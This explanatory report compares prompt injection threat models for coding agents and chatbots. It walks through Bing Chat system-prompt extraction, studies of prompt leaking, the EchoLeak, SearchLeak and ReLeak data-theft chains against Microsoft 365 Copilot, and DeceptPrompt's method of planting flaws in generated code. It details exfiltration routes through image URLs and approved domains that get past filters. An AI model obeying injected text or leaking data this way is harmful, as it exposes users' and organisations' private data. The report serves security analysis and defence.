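# Prompt injection against code-generating and conversational AI systems: how the threat models differ

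## What prompt injection is and how a threat model describes it

Prompt injection is an attack in which the language model in a piece of software follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the idea with the example of a recruiter's screening tool. The tool's developer instructs the model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The attack succeeds if the model obeys that sentence instead of treating it as part of the CV to be scored.

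In a coding agent, a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. A computer carries out much of the agent's output, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a person. The same attack technique can therefore cause very different harm in the two settings.

### One context for instructions and data

A model produces its answer from its context, which is all the text it has been given at that moment. The context begins with a system prompt, in which the operator (the company or developer that runs the application) gives standing instructions on what the application is for and how it should behave. The user's message follows. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how, in an agent, the controlling software also adds the earlier conversation, the model's calls to outside tools and what those tools returned, such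 as a web page or the contents of a file. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token.

Developers use role tags to mark passages as system prompt, user message or tool result. The system prompt is meant to have the most authority, followed by the user message, while tool results are meant to serve only as information. But the tags are part of the same input sequence as the text they label, and a model can rely on other clues to identify who is speaking.

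*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which clues most affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given word. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the trace that the tags leave. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, so style outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

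Mixing data with commands caused security problems before language models. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written application passes it to the database to run. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the flaw in language models as similar. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented if the programmer sends the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Current language models offer no such separation, and David C thinks they may never offer it.

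Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint, try to turn that suspicion into a proof. Suppose an ideal observer examines a model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

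P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce representations with the same distribution and 1 if the two sets never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best observer errs 5% of the time. For the vectors at the model's input some overlap is certain, since the word "you" has the same vector in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. For the deeper layers, where the computation determines what the system does, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is the weakest point of the argument. Their result also concerns guarantees only. It rules out perfect prevention within such a model and leaves open how rare failures could become. Nor does it cover systems that enforce separation by construction, for example with a conventional program outside the model that decides which tool calls may go ahead.

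Attempts to make the model itself separate instructions from data are recent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for doing so. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data words, so the same word has a different vector as data than as an instruction. Models with this change scored better on separation. But both kinds of text still pass through the same later layers, so the rotation makes the distinction easier to learn without enforcing it.

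Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because instructions are often part of the data. A summary of an email should mention that the sender requested payment by Friday, and a model that discarded every imperative sentence would leave this out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore requires a model neither to follow instructions it finds in the data nor to suppress them when the task needs them.

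### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person using the system types the attack. The aim may be to override the operator's rules or to make the model repeat them, as in the 2022 experiments on prompt leaking. In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email, a source file or the job candidate's CV. NIST notes that an indirect attacker is a third party rather than the system's user, and that the user is often the victim.

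Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety restrictions, whereas prompt injection exploits the lack of a boundary between instructions and other people's text. Usage varies, however. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the security foundation OWASP, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It also counts a user's accidental input as direct injection if the input changes the model's behaviour in an unexpected way.

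Sources also disagree on how to label malicious rule files. Rule files are project files of standing instructions that a coding agent reads, such as AGENTS.md. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, classifies a malicious rule file as direct injection because the agent inserts the file's text into every request. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies it as indirect injection. If the distinction depends on who typed the text, "indirect" fits better, because a developer who opens a stranger's project did not type the file. Lee and colleagues are still right that the agent receives the file's text without anyone having to look for it.

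### What a threat model states

A threat model sets out what a defender wants to protect, who attacks it, and what the attacker wants and can do. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence.

*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, has a compact threat model. Its attacker can write or influence retrieved material and tool results, but cannot edit the system prompt, the defensive software or the scoring. The user's request is innocent. The attacker succeeds if the model reveals a planted secret, emits a particular override word or selects a forbidden action. Changing any of these conditions changes what a test result means. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, for instance, assumes an attacker who writes the text once, before seeing any output. An attacker who can revise the text after seeing the system's responses is stronger,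 and may get past a defence that stops a one-time attacker.

Security engineers usually divide what needs protecting into three properties:

- Confidentiality: only people with a right to the information can read it.
- Integrity: data and systems stay as their owners intend, without unauthorised changes.
- Availability: the system works when people need it.

NIST gives examples of indirect prompt injection that compromise confidentiality (which it calls privacy), integrity and availability. An attack compromises confidentiality when it makes an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, integrity when it makes a chatbot give a false summary of its sources, and availability when it makes a chatbot work through a long, pointless task before answering.

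Lee and colleagues name only two security properties, the confidentiality and integrity of the user's machine. Their attacker wants to extract any data from it or run any command on it without the user's consent. They consider two adversaries. One controls files inside the workspace (the project folder open in the editor) but cannot reach files outside it. The other has no access to the machine and waits for the user or the agent to fetch malicious material. Leaving out availability barely weakens the model, since an attacker who can run any command can also delete the project.

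### Four conditions for harm

An injection does damage only when four conditions hold together:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model's context.
2. The model follows it.
3. The model's output reaches a destination that acts on it.
4. That destination has the authority to do damage.

The output destination in the third condition may be a reader, a browser, a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a test runner, or a build pipeline. A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software, and these jobs often hold credentials. NIST treats output handling as a separate source of vulnerability. Some applications insert a model's output into part of a web page or use it to build a command that runs without human supervision. In an agent, the result of one action goes back into the context for the next, so one successful injection can bring in more of the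 attacker's text.

An example with a harmless request shows how much the last two conditions matter. Suppose a stranger adds a line to the documentation of a free software library, asking any AI system to begin the next thing it writes with the word "marigold". A student pastes the page into a chatbot without tools and asks for a summary. The line is now in the context, the model follows it, and the summary opens with "marigold". The destination is the student, and the only effect is brief confusion.

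A programmer then gives the same page to a coding agent and asks for a short Python script that uses the library. The same line enters the context and the model follows it again, so the script opens with "marigold" on a line of its own. This time the agent passes the output to the Python interpreter, which runs it as code. The interpreter treats the word as a name, finds that it is undefined and stops with an error. If the agent also has permission to publish its work, the faulty script can reach other people's computers.

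The stranger's words and the model's mistake are the same in both cases. Only the destination and its authority have changed, and an attacker with a harmful goal would benefit from that change. In the worst case, according to David C, an injection into a system that calls tools based on a model's output can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a holder of privileges whom someone without them can trick into using them.

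In practice, the first two conditions also change. A coding agent may open files and pages that its user has never looked at, which gives strangers more ways to put text into its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that the security properties of an injection depend on the user's task and the surrounding system as well as on the injected words, and criticises defences and benchmarks that treat injection as a uniform threat.

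### Attackers and objectives

In a January 2026 analysis, Maloyan and Namiot describe three levels of attacker against coding assistants, each with all the abilities of the one before. A content injector can publish web pages or documentation and can post bug reports, proposed changes or code comments in public repositories, but has no access to private ones. A tool publisher can also release add-ons for the agent, including servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A network attacker can also intercept or redirect traffic. None of them can directly edit the agent's system prompt, intercept the main channel between user and agent, or reach anything on the user's machine that the agent does not expose.

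A tool publisher cannot attack a chatbot that has no tools. A content injector still can, and succeeds whenever a user pastes in a document containing the injected instructions or the operator's own software retrieves one. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, whom the three levels leave out.

Maloyan and Namiot also list five objectives. Most of them survive the move to a chatbot without tools only in a weaker form.

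| Objective | Against a coding agent | Against a chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Source code, passwords, access keys and other sensitive files | The system prompt and whatever private material the context holds |
| Code injection | Malware, flaws or a backdoor (code that gives an attacker hidden access or control) enter the project | Possible only if a person copies and runs the code in an answer |
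| Privilege escalation | Greater access to the system, or access to further services | Does not apply, since the chatbot has no access to extend |
| Denial of service | Interrupted work, corrupted projects, wasted computing resources | Slow, empty or unusable answers |
| Persistence | Altered settings or an installed backdoor | Lasts as long as the conversation, or longer if the chatbot keeps a memory |

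To steal data from such a chatbot, an attacker also needs a way to receive it. A direct attacker can read it in the chatbot's answer, but an indirect attacker needs exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read, and may need the user's help. NIST describes a demonstration in which an injected instruction led a chatbot to coax a user into giving a name, which the chatbot could then pass on by suggesting a web address containing it. A chat window that loads images automatically can send data the same way without a click, so the software that displays an answer is also an output destination.

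The five attack objectives for coding assistants omit the harm a chatbot can most easily cause, which is misleading its reader. NIST's examples include false summaries, hidden sources, recommendations of fraudulent products and links to counterfeit login pages. These are integrity failures that involve no code, so there is little reason to include them in a list for coding assistants.

### Questions for each case

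Seven questions bring the parts of a threat model to bear on a particular attack:

- Through what entry point did the text reach the context, and who put it there?
- What was the attacker's goal?
- What was the output destination, and what authority did it have?
- Who was the victim: the user, the operator, or people who later installed the software?
- When did the harm occur? A false answer misleads when someone reads it, while a flaw in published code can wait for months.
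- How could anyone detect it? *The Devil is in the Context* points out that the visibility of the injected instruction affects whether a user or an automated filter can catch it.
- What does repair involve? A user can discard a bad answer, but the owner of a stolen password has to replace it, and the maintainers of altered code have to reach everyone who installed it.

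## Bing Chat and the extraction of a chatbot's instructions

In February 2023 Microsoft gave the public partial access to a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. On 9 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, posted on Twitter what appeared to be the chatbot's system prompt. He had asked the chatbot briefly, in ordinary English, for the text at the start of its context. According to Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023), the chatbot replied that it could not ignore its earlier instructions, then quoted them, beginning with its code name, Sydney.

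Willison (2023), a software developer, copied some of the rules to his blog the same day. Under these rules, the chatbot had to identify itself as "Bing Search", keep the name Sydney private and not write jokes, poems or other creative work for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. It was to decline requests to see or change the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* summarised other rules, which required informative answers and gave 2021 as the end of the model's internal knowledge. None of the rules in these reports contains a password or anyone's personal data.

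A language model can invent plausible instructions, and The Decoder's article *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the text might be hallucinated or out of date. Liu pointed out that the chatbot kept producing similar wording. On 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database. Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications at the company, told The Verge that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project and that Microsoft was phasing it out. She described the supposedly permanent rules as "part of an evolving list of controls".

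This was a direct injection in which Liu was both user and attacker. The output appeared on his own screen, so he didn't need the exfiltration route that stealing other people's data would require. The victim was the operator, Microsoft, which lost the confidentiality of its instructions. Liu made the attack easy to detect by publishing what he found. If he hadn't, the only trace would have been a conversation with a search engine.

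### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Less than three months earlier, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, had measured how easily such attacks worked on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each giving the model a task such as correcting grammar, and inserted an attack in place of the user's text.

"Ignore Previous Prompt" tested two kinds of attack separately. In goal hijacking, which is a failure of integrity, the attacker tries to make the model abandon its task and print a phrase the attacker chose. In prompt leaking, which is a failure of confidentiality, the attacker tries to make it print the application's own instructions. Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6%. The gap may partly be because a hijacker supplies the words to print, while a leak requires the model to find and copy the application's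 instructions.

Both rates depended heavily on the wording of the attack, and the hijacking rate also depended on the model. Three wordings of the leaking request succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time. Hijacking text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five GPT-3 versions tested, succeeded 58.6% of the time with a hostile target phrase and 70% with a harmless one. The weakest model, text-ada-001, printed the hostile phrase in only 13.8% of attempts.

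### Whether current systems still reveal their prompts

Most deployed applications still reveal their instructions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent every request ten times. Because the real prompts were hidden, they asked developers to confirm leaks where they could reach them. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed in content and two researchers independently accepted it. In all, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

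About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions telling the model to keep its prompt private. Such instructions often fail, but this figure cannot show how much they help, because nobody could read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four models known system prompts, tried to extract them, and scored how close in meaning the extracted text was to the original, with 1 for identical text. The average score was 0.719 without any defence and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, a reduction of 6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction made the result slightly worse. Adding a long description of known attacks to the prompt lowered the average to 0.587.

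Yang and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from a shift in attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it generates each word. In successful attacks, attention moved from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's request during the first part of the answer.

Zheng and colleagues report a more dramatic result, extraction from all 41 commercial models they tested, but it deserves less confidence. For most of the models they had no original prompt to compare with, and counted a success when repeated attempts gave similar answers. By their own grading, 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim and 68% contained little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. A model could consistently describe its usual behaviour without quoting any hidden text. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as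 their developer and six of those never named the right one. The method did recover a close match, with a similarity score of 0.89, to the Grok prompt that xAI, its developer, had already published.

Secrets are much harder to extract from the largest laboratories' newest models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) covers 363 models listed by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The remaining 17 could not hold a text conversation.

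GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the 50. About 2,700 conversations in one late stage of the campaign produced only one more code, so these models did resist repeated attempts at extraction. Newer models were not always more resistant. For example, GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did.

Serpa and colleagues caution that a failure to get the code shows only that their attempts failed. They counted exact copies, so they would have missed a partial or encoded disclosure. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might treat a credit-card number differently. Keeping one short string secret is also different from hiding a page of rules. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction with equivalent meaning as a leak, even if the model never quotes its prompt and the reconstruction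 takes several conversations.

### Whether a leaked prompt does harm

Platforms do not agree on how serious a leak is. Yang and colleagues notified six platforms, and all of them acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, but the other four assigned no severity level.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It attributes the real risk to what developers put in the prompt or rely on it to enforce, rather than to disclosure of the wording itself. Attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by using the application and watching how it responds. xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompt is consistent with this advice, since an operator cannot rely on the secrecy of rules it has published.

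The reported Bing rules fit it too, since knowing that a chatbot has a code name and will not write jokes for heads of state is of little use to an attacker. But many developers do not follow OWASP's advice. Of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined, 1.6% exposed access secrets, such as private keys and service addresses. One popular travel planner had the key to a commercial map service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. Another 2.9% revealed developers' personal details, including some home addresses, and 4.7% revealed material from private documents.

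Business rules are a less obvious case. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who reads the prompt gains almost nothing if the bank's payment software enforces the limit, but learns which instruction to attack if the prompt is the only safeguard. In that case, the bank's mistake was relying on a language model to enforce the limit, and keeping the prompt secret would only have hidden the mistake for a while.

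OWASP's argument is weaker when the prompt's wording has value. Every leaked prompt in the study by Yang and colleagues revealed how the application worked in enough detail for a competitor to copy it. A developer can move a key out of the prompt, but the instructions that make the product useful have to stay in the context.

Leaked prompts can also help with a later attack on someone else. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *QueryIPI* with coding agents, whose internal prompts include descriptions of the tools they can use. In their threat model, the attacker publishes a malicious add-on tool whose description the agent reads as part of its context. The developer is the victim of this indirect injection, which is meant to make the agent run the attacker's command whatever the developer has asked for.

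Xie and colleagues used leaked prompts to simulate five commercial coding agents. A program then wrote malicious tool descriptions under three conditions: with no knowledge of the agent's internal prompt, with a related version already available online, and with the full text. Each rate comes from 100 combinations of a command and a user's request.

| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public version | Full internal prompt |
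|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Knowing the prompt made a large difference on average, and an inexact copy helped as much as the real one. In a separate test, descriptions the program had refined on more examples succeeded about 50% of the time against the actual products. That test had no comparison without the leaked prompt, so only the simulations provide evidence of the prompt's contribution.

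These results count against the claim that a leaked prompt is harmless. An attacker can extract a prompt in their own session and use it months later to attack a developer's computer. But the results give little support to secrecy as a defence, because 61% of attacks on Cline succeeded even though the attacker knew nothing of its prompt. An agent with permission to run commands can follow instructions in a stranger's tool description, and hiding the prompt doesn't fix that weakness. Still, an operator with a choice has some reason not to give attackers the exact text.

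### Keeping secrets and decisions out of the prompt

OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model cannot directly access. In the travel planner, the model could send the names of two towns to the developer's server, which would add the key, call the map service and return only the route. Since the key would never enter the context, no request to the model could extract it.

A conventional program should also control access by checking who the user is and what that person may do, regardless of what the model has written. The bank's limit, for example, belongs in its payment software. When an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests using several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. Serpa and colleagues add that a second language model should not be the only judge of a decision with serious consequences.

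Yang and colleagues compared seven defences meant to keep an application's prompt hidden. Extra instructions left the applications useful but stopped few leaks. Screening the answers, or replacing the written prompt with trained vectors, gave better protection but made the applications less useful. They propose a defence that adds trained vectors after the defensive instruction to keep the model's attention on it. In their tests, it matched the strongest existing defences and kept the applications more useful.

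None of these measures can undo a leak. The Verge reported that Liu's original query later stopped working on Bing, apparently because Microsoft had blocked it, but by then the rules were on Twitter and Willison's blog. Public repositories now collect the prompts of more than 30 AI products, according to Serpa and colleagues. An operator can rewrite its rules, but simulations by Xie and colleagues suggest that related versions remain useful to attackers.

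Deleting an exposed password or key from the prompt is not enough either. The map service will accept the key from anyone who has it until the owner cancels it. The owner then has to issue a new key, update every program that used the old one, and check the service's records for what strangers did in the meantime.

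## EchoLeak and the theft of private data through an assistant

Kevin Liu's request to Bing Chat exposed only Microsoft's instructions. An assistant that searches a company's email and files can expose much more, and most of it belongs to people other than the operator. Employees use one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs to summarise messages or find information about a project. It can read whatever the employee using it can read.

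In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, describes an attacker who wants confidential information from an organisation's files or messages. The attacker cannot use Copilot themselves, because it answers only the organisation's own users, but they can send an employee an ordinary email with no malware attached. The threat model also assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally for normal work.

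### From an incoming email to an outgoing request

The attacker's email contained instructions for the model. Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, should have stopped the text from reaching the model, but it did not flag the email. In the researchers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) attributes such failures partly to a shortage of good examples of real injections for training classifiers.

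The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and added them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An email about one narrow subject would probably come up only for questions about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long email that covered many office topics. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for a variety of questions, which put the outsider's text in the same context as the company's documents.

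The model followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is also a "confused deputy" problem, a concept David C's article applied to language models, because Copilot had the right to read the documents but the sender did not.

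Anything in the context could leak, such as the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation. The data at risk therefore depended partly on what the employee asked. For example, a question about salaries could expose salary records to the attacker.

The data in the address reached the attacker only when the employee's browser displayed the answer. Copilot had presented the address as the location of an image, and a browser automatically requests each image on a page. The server that receives the request can record the full address. If the address contains a project's name and budget, the request delivers both to the attacker, even if no image exists. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

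Microsoft had two restrictions on outgoing content that should have prevented this. First, Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed some valid ways of writing a link. Second, the Copilot page's Content Security Policy listed the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch content from an address supplied to it. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the private text in the address.

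The researchers had first found a version that required the employee to click a link, and then one that required accepting an invitation to a website. The Teams route required neither, so they described EchoLeak as a "zero-click" vulnerability. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context, but this was a normal use of the product and gave no reason for suspicion.

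### How the attack differs from prompt extraction

Liu attacked through his own conversation, but the attacker in EchoLeak is a third party who never sees the chatbot's answer, and so needs a way to send data out as well as a way to get instructions in. The victims are the employee, the employer and anyone whose information is in the documents.

The attacker also cannot control when the theft happens. An email can sit in a mailbox until the employee asks the assistant a suitable question, which may be long after the email arrives.

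Detection is also harder, because the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it and the browser's request went to a legitimate Microsoft service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack on ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email made the Deep Research agent, which had access to a Gmail account, send data from the inbox to an attacker's web address. The request came from the research service rather than the user's browser, so the browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it.

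### Severity, repair and evidence of exploitation

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. According to both, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user.

Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June, the same day that Aim Labs released its research. Little public information exists about the repair, but Reddy and Gujral mention reports of two changes. One removes certain links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and the other lets organisations prevent Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Both changes limit what enters the model's context. Microsoft may also have closed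 the outgoing route through Teams, but Reddy and Gujral's account does not establish this.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means only that the researchers' demonstration worked on a commercial product.

EchoLeak's basic technique was also already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An attacker's email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, but the data was sent only if the user clicked it. Willison (2025), a software developer, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

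### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through a language model:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker can control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Copilot could read the employee's files, it retrieved emails from strangers, and its answers could make a browser send requests. Many coding agents also have access to private data, including passwords and access keys, while reading untrusted content and having a way to send data out.

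The trifecta is useful because it does not depend on the model detecting an attack. Designers assume that an injection may succeed and work out what the attacker could then obtain. Removing any one of the three capabilities would have stopped EchoLeak, though the drawbacks would have differed.

Without access to private data, Copilot could have leaked little beyond the employee's own questions. It would also have lost most of its value, because employees use it to search their mail and documents. Limiting its access to the material each task needs is more practical. This would not prevent an attack, but it would reduce how much an attacker could take.

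Removing untrusted content would have kept the attacker's email out of the context. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user explicitly requests it. An employee who wanted Copilot to compare a customer's complaint with the company's own records would then have to explicitly ask it to include the complaint. Internal and outside material are also difficult to keep separate. If an employee saves a supplier's document in a company folder, for instance, the software may treat it as internal.

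Without external communication, Copilot would still have retrieved the email, followed its instructions and written the private text into an address, but the browser would not have requested that address. The employee would have received a strange or unhelpful answer, which is a failure of integrity, but the data would have stayed inside the company. Of the three changes, this one may reduce the assistant's usefulness the least, because an assistant can summarise a report without loading images from unknown servers. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon took this approach to fix a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q for Business, which no longer displays links as clickable.

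Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion in a table that compares defences with the stages of EchoLeak. They expect that a strict Content Security Policy would stop the automatic theft, but that labelling outside text for the model would not. The table is theoretical, because they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A model with no private data and no outgoing connection can still give false answers, and an agent that can edit files can still delete them.

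### When displaying an answer becomes an action

EchoLeak only required Copilot to write an answer, as any chatbot does, not to run a program or send an email. The software that formatted the answer as a page treated part of the text as something to fetch. If Copilot had displayed the same answer as plain text, the employee would have seen a long web address and the browser would not have contacted the attacker.

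Whether a system only converses therefore depends on the whole product as well as the model. Adding images to a chat window lets the model's output cause network requests, though the developer may regard it as a change in appearance. Any feature that processes an answer automatically, such as a link preview, could do the same.

### SearchLeak and the limits of the repair

In June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, the data security company Varonis published a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that Microsoft rated critical and has since fixed.

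The attacker sent the employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text that should have been treated as a search query, but Copilot followed it as an instruction. After the employee clicked once, Copilot searched their mailbox and placed the title of an email in the address of an image. Email titles can contain security codes for logging in to other services, so even one title could help an attacker take over an account. Copilot could also search the employee's calendar and the company files they had access to.

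Microsoft's safeguard converted the answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displayed its answers as it wrote them, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The Content Security Policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then used its own servers to request the attacker's web address, which contained the email title.

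The reported changes after EchoLeak would not have stopped SearchLeak. Both changes dealt with outside content such as emails, but SearchLeak's instructions came through a link and reached Copilot as if the employee had typed them. Blocking the Teams service would not have helped either, because the data left through Bing.

A broader restriction on outgoing content would have stopped the automatic theft in both cases. A Content Security Policy controls which domains a browser contacts, but not what the servers at those domains do next. An approved service that fetches any address it receives can therefore pass data to an unapproved domain. Varonis advises companies to check their lists of approved domains for such services, and to make answers safe before the browser displays any part of them.

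Repairing one route at a time has not been enough. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026. They came from the team that had found EchoLeak, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks. As in EchoLeak, each attack began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways in which the data left:

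- The browser loaded an image through Bing, which passed the private text to the attacker's server.
- Copilot created a document containing an address with the private text in it, and Microsoft's background software then visited the address.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly to the attacker.

Microsoft patched all three between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

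A stricter rule for images would have stopped only the first of these attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the second could send data out after the conversation had ended, so a safeguard in the chat window would have come too late. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs the model has written. According to Microsoft's documentation, the interpreter blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got data out anyway. Restrictions on outgoing content can contain an injection the model has already followed, but they have to cover every part of the product that can contact another server.

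## Planting flaws in code that a model writes

A model that writes code but cannot run it gives an attacker less access than Copilot's code interpreter did. It may have no private files to steal and no connection to another server. But developers copy its code into projects that later run on other people's machines, so an attacker who can influence the code can use it to reach those machines.

*MaPPing Your Model* (Heibel and Lowd, 2024) describes a threat model in which the developer wants correct and secure code but may not check it closely. The attacker wants the code to contain a flaw but otherwise work, because a developer is more likely to keep code that passes its tests. People also tend to trust an automated suggestion over their own knowledge, which psychologists call automation bias.

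The flaw may be a missing security check, a function with a known weakness or a malicious dependency (a third-party package that the program needs). The attacker's text can arrive through a document the assistant retrieves, a rule file or a tool's output. These are all indirect injections, and the developer is the first victim. Heibel and Lowd also consider an attacker who can edit the system prompt.

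### A flaw that passes its test

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that finds a patient's phone number in a clinic's database. A safe version contains this line:

```python
db.execute("SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark holds a place for the surname, which the program passes to the database separately, as a parameter. This prevents SQL injection.

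An unsafe version builds the whole command as one piece of text:

```python
db.execute("SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

The database now relies on the quotation marks to find where the surname ends. Someone who types a carefully chosen value instead of a surname can change the command and may be able to read other patients' records.

Both versions would pass a functional test that looks up "Okafor" and checks that the right number comes back. A test with "O'Brien" would expose the unsafe version, because the apostrophe ends the surname early and the database reports an error. But a developer who only wants to know whether the search works may not think of that test.

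### DeceptPrompt

In *DeceptPrompt*, Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023) tried to produce this kind of flaw with text that mentioned neither security nor the flaw. The attacker could add about ten sentences of harmless background, such as remarks on the history of a programming language, before or after the developer's request. The attacker could not see the model's internals but could read the probability it gave to each possible next token.

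For each task, the researchers obtained secure code from the model and edited it by hand to include a chosen flaw. A program then repeatedly reworded the added sentences and kept the versions that made the flawed code more likely. It scored the working part of the code separately from the flawed part, to avoid choosing wordings that produced the flaw but broke the code.

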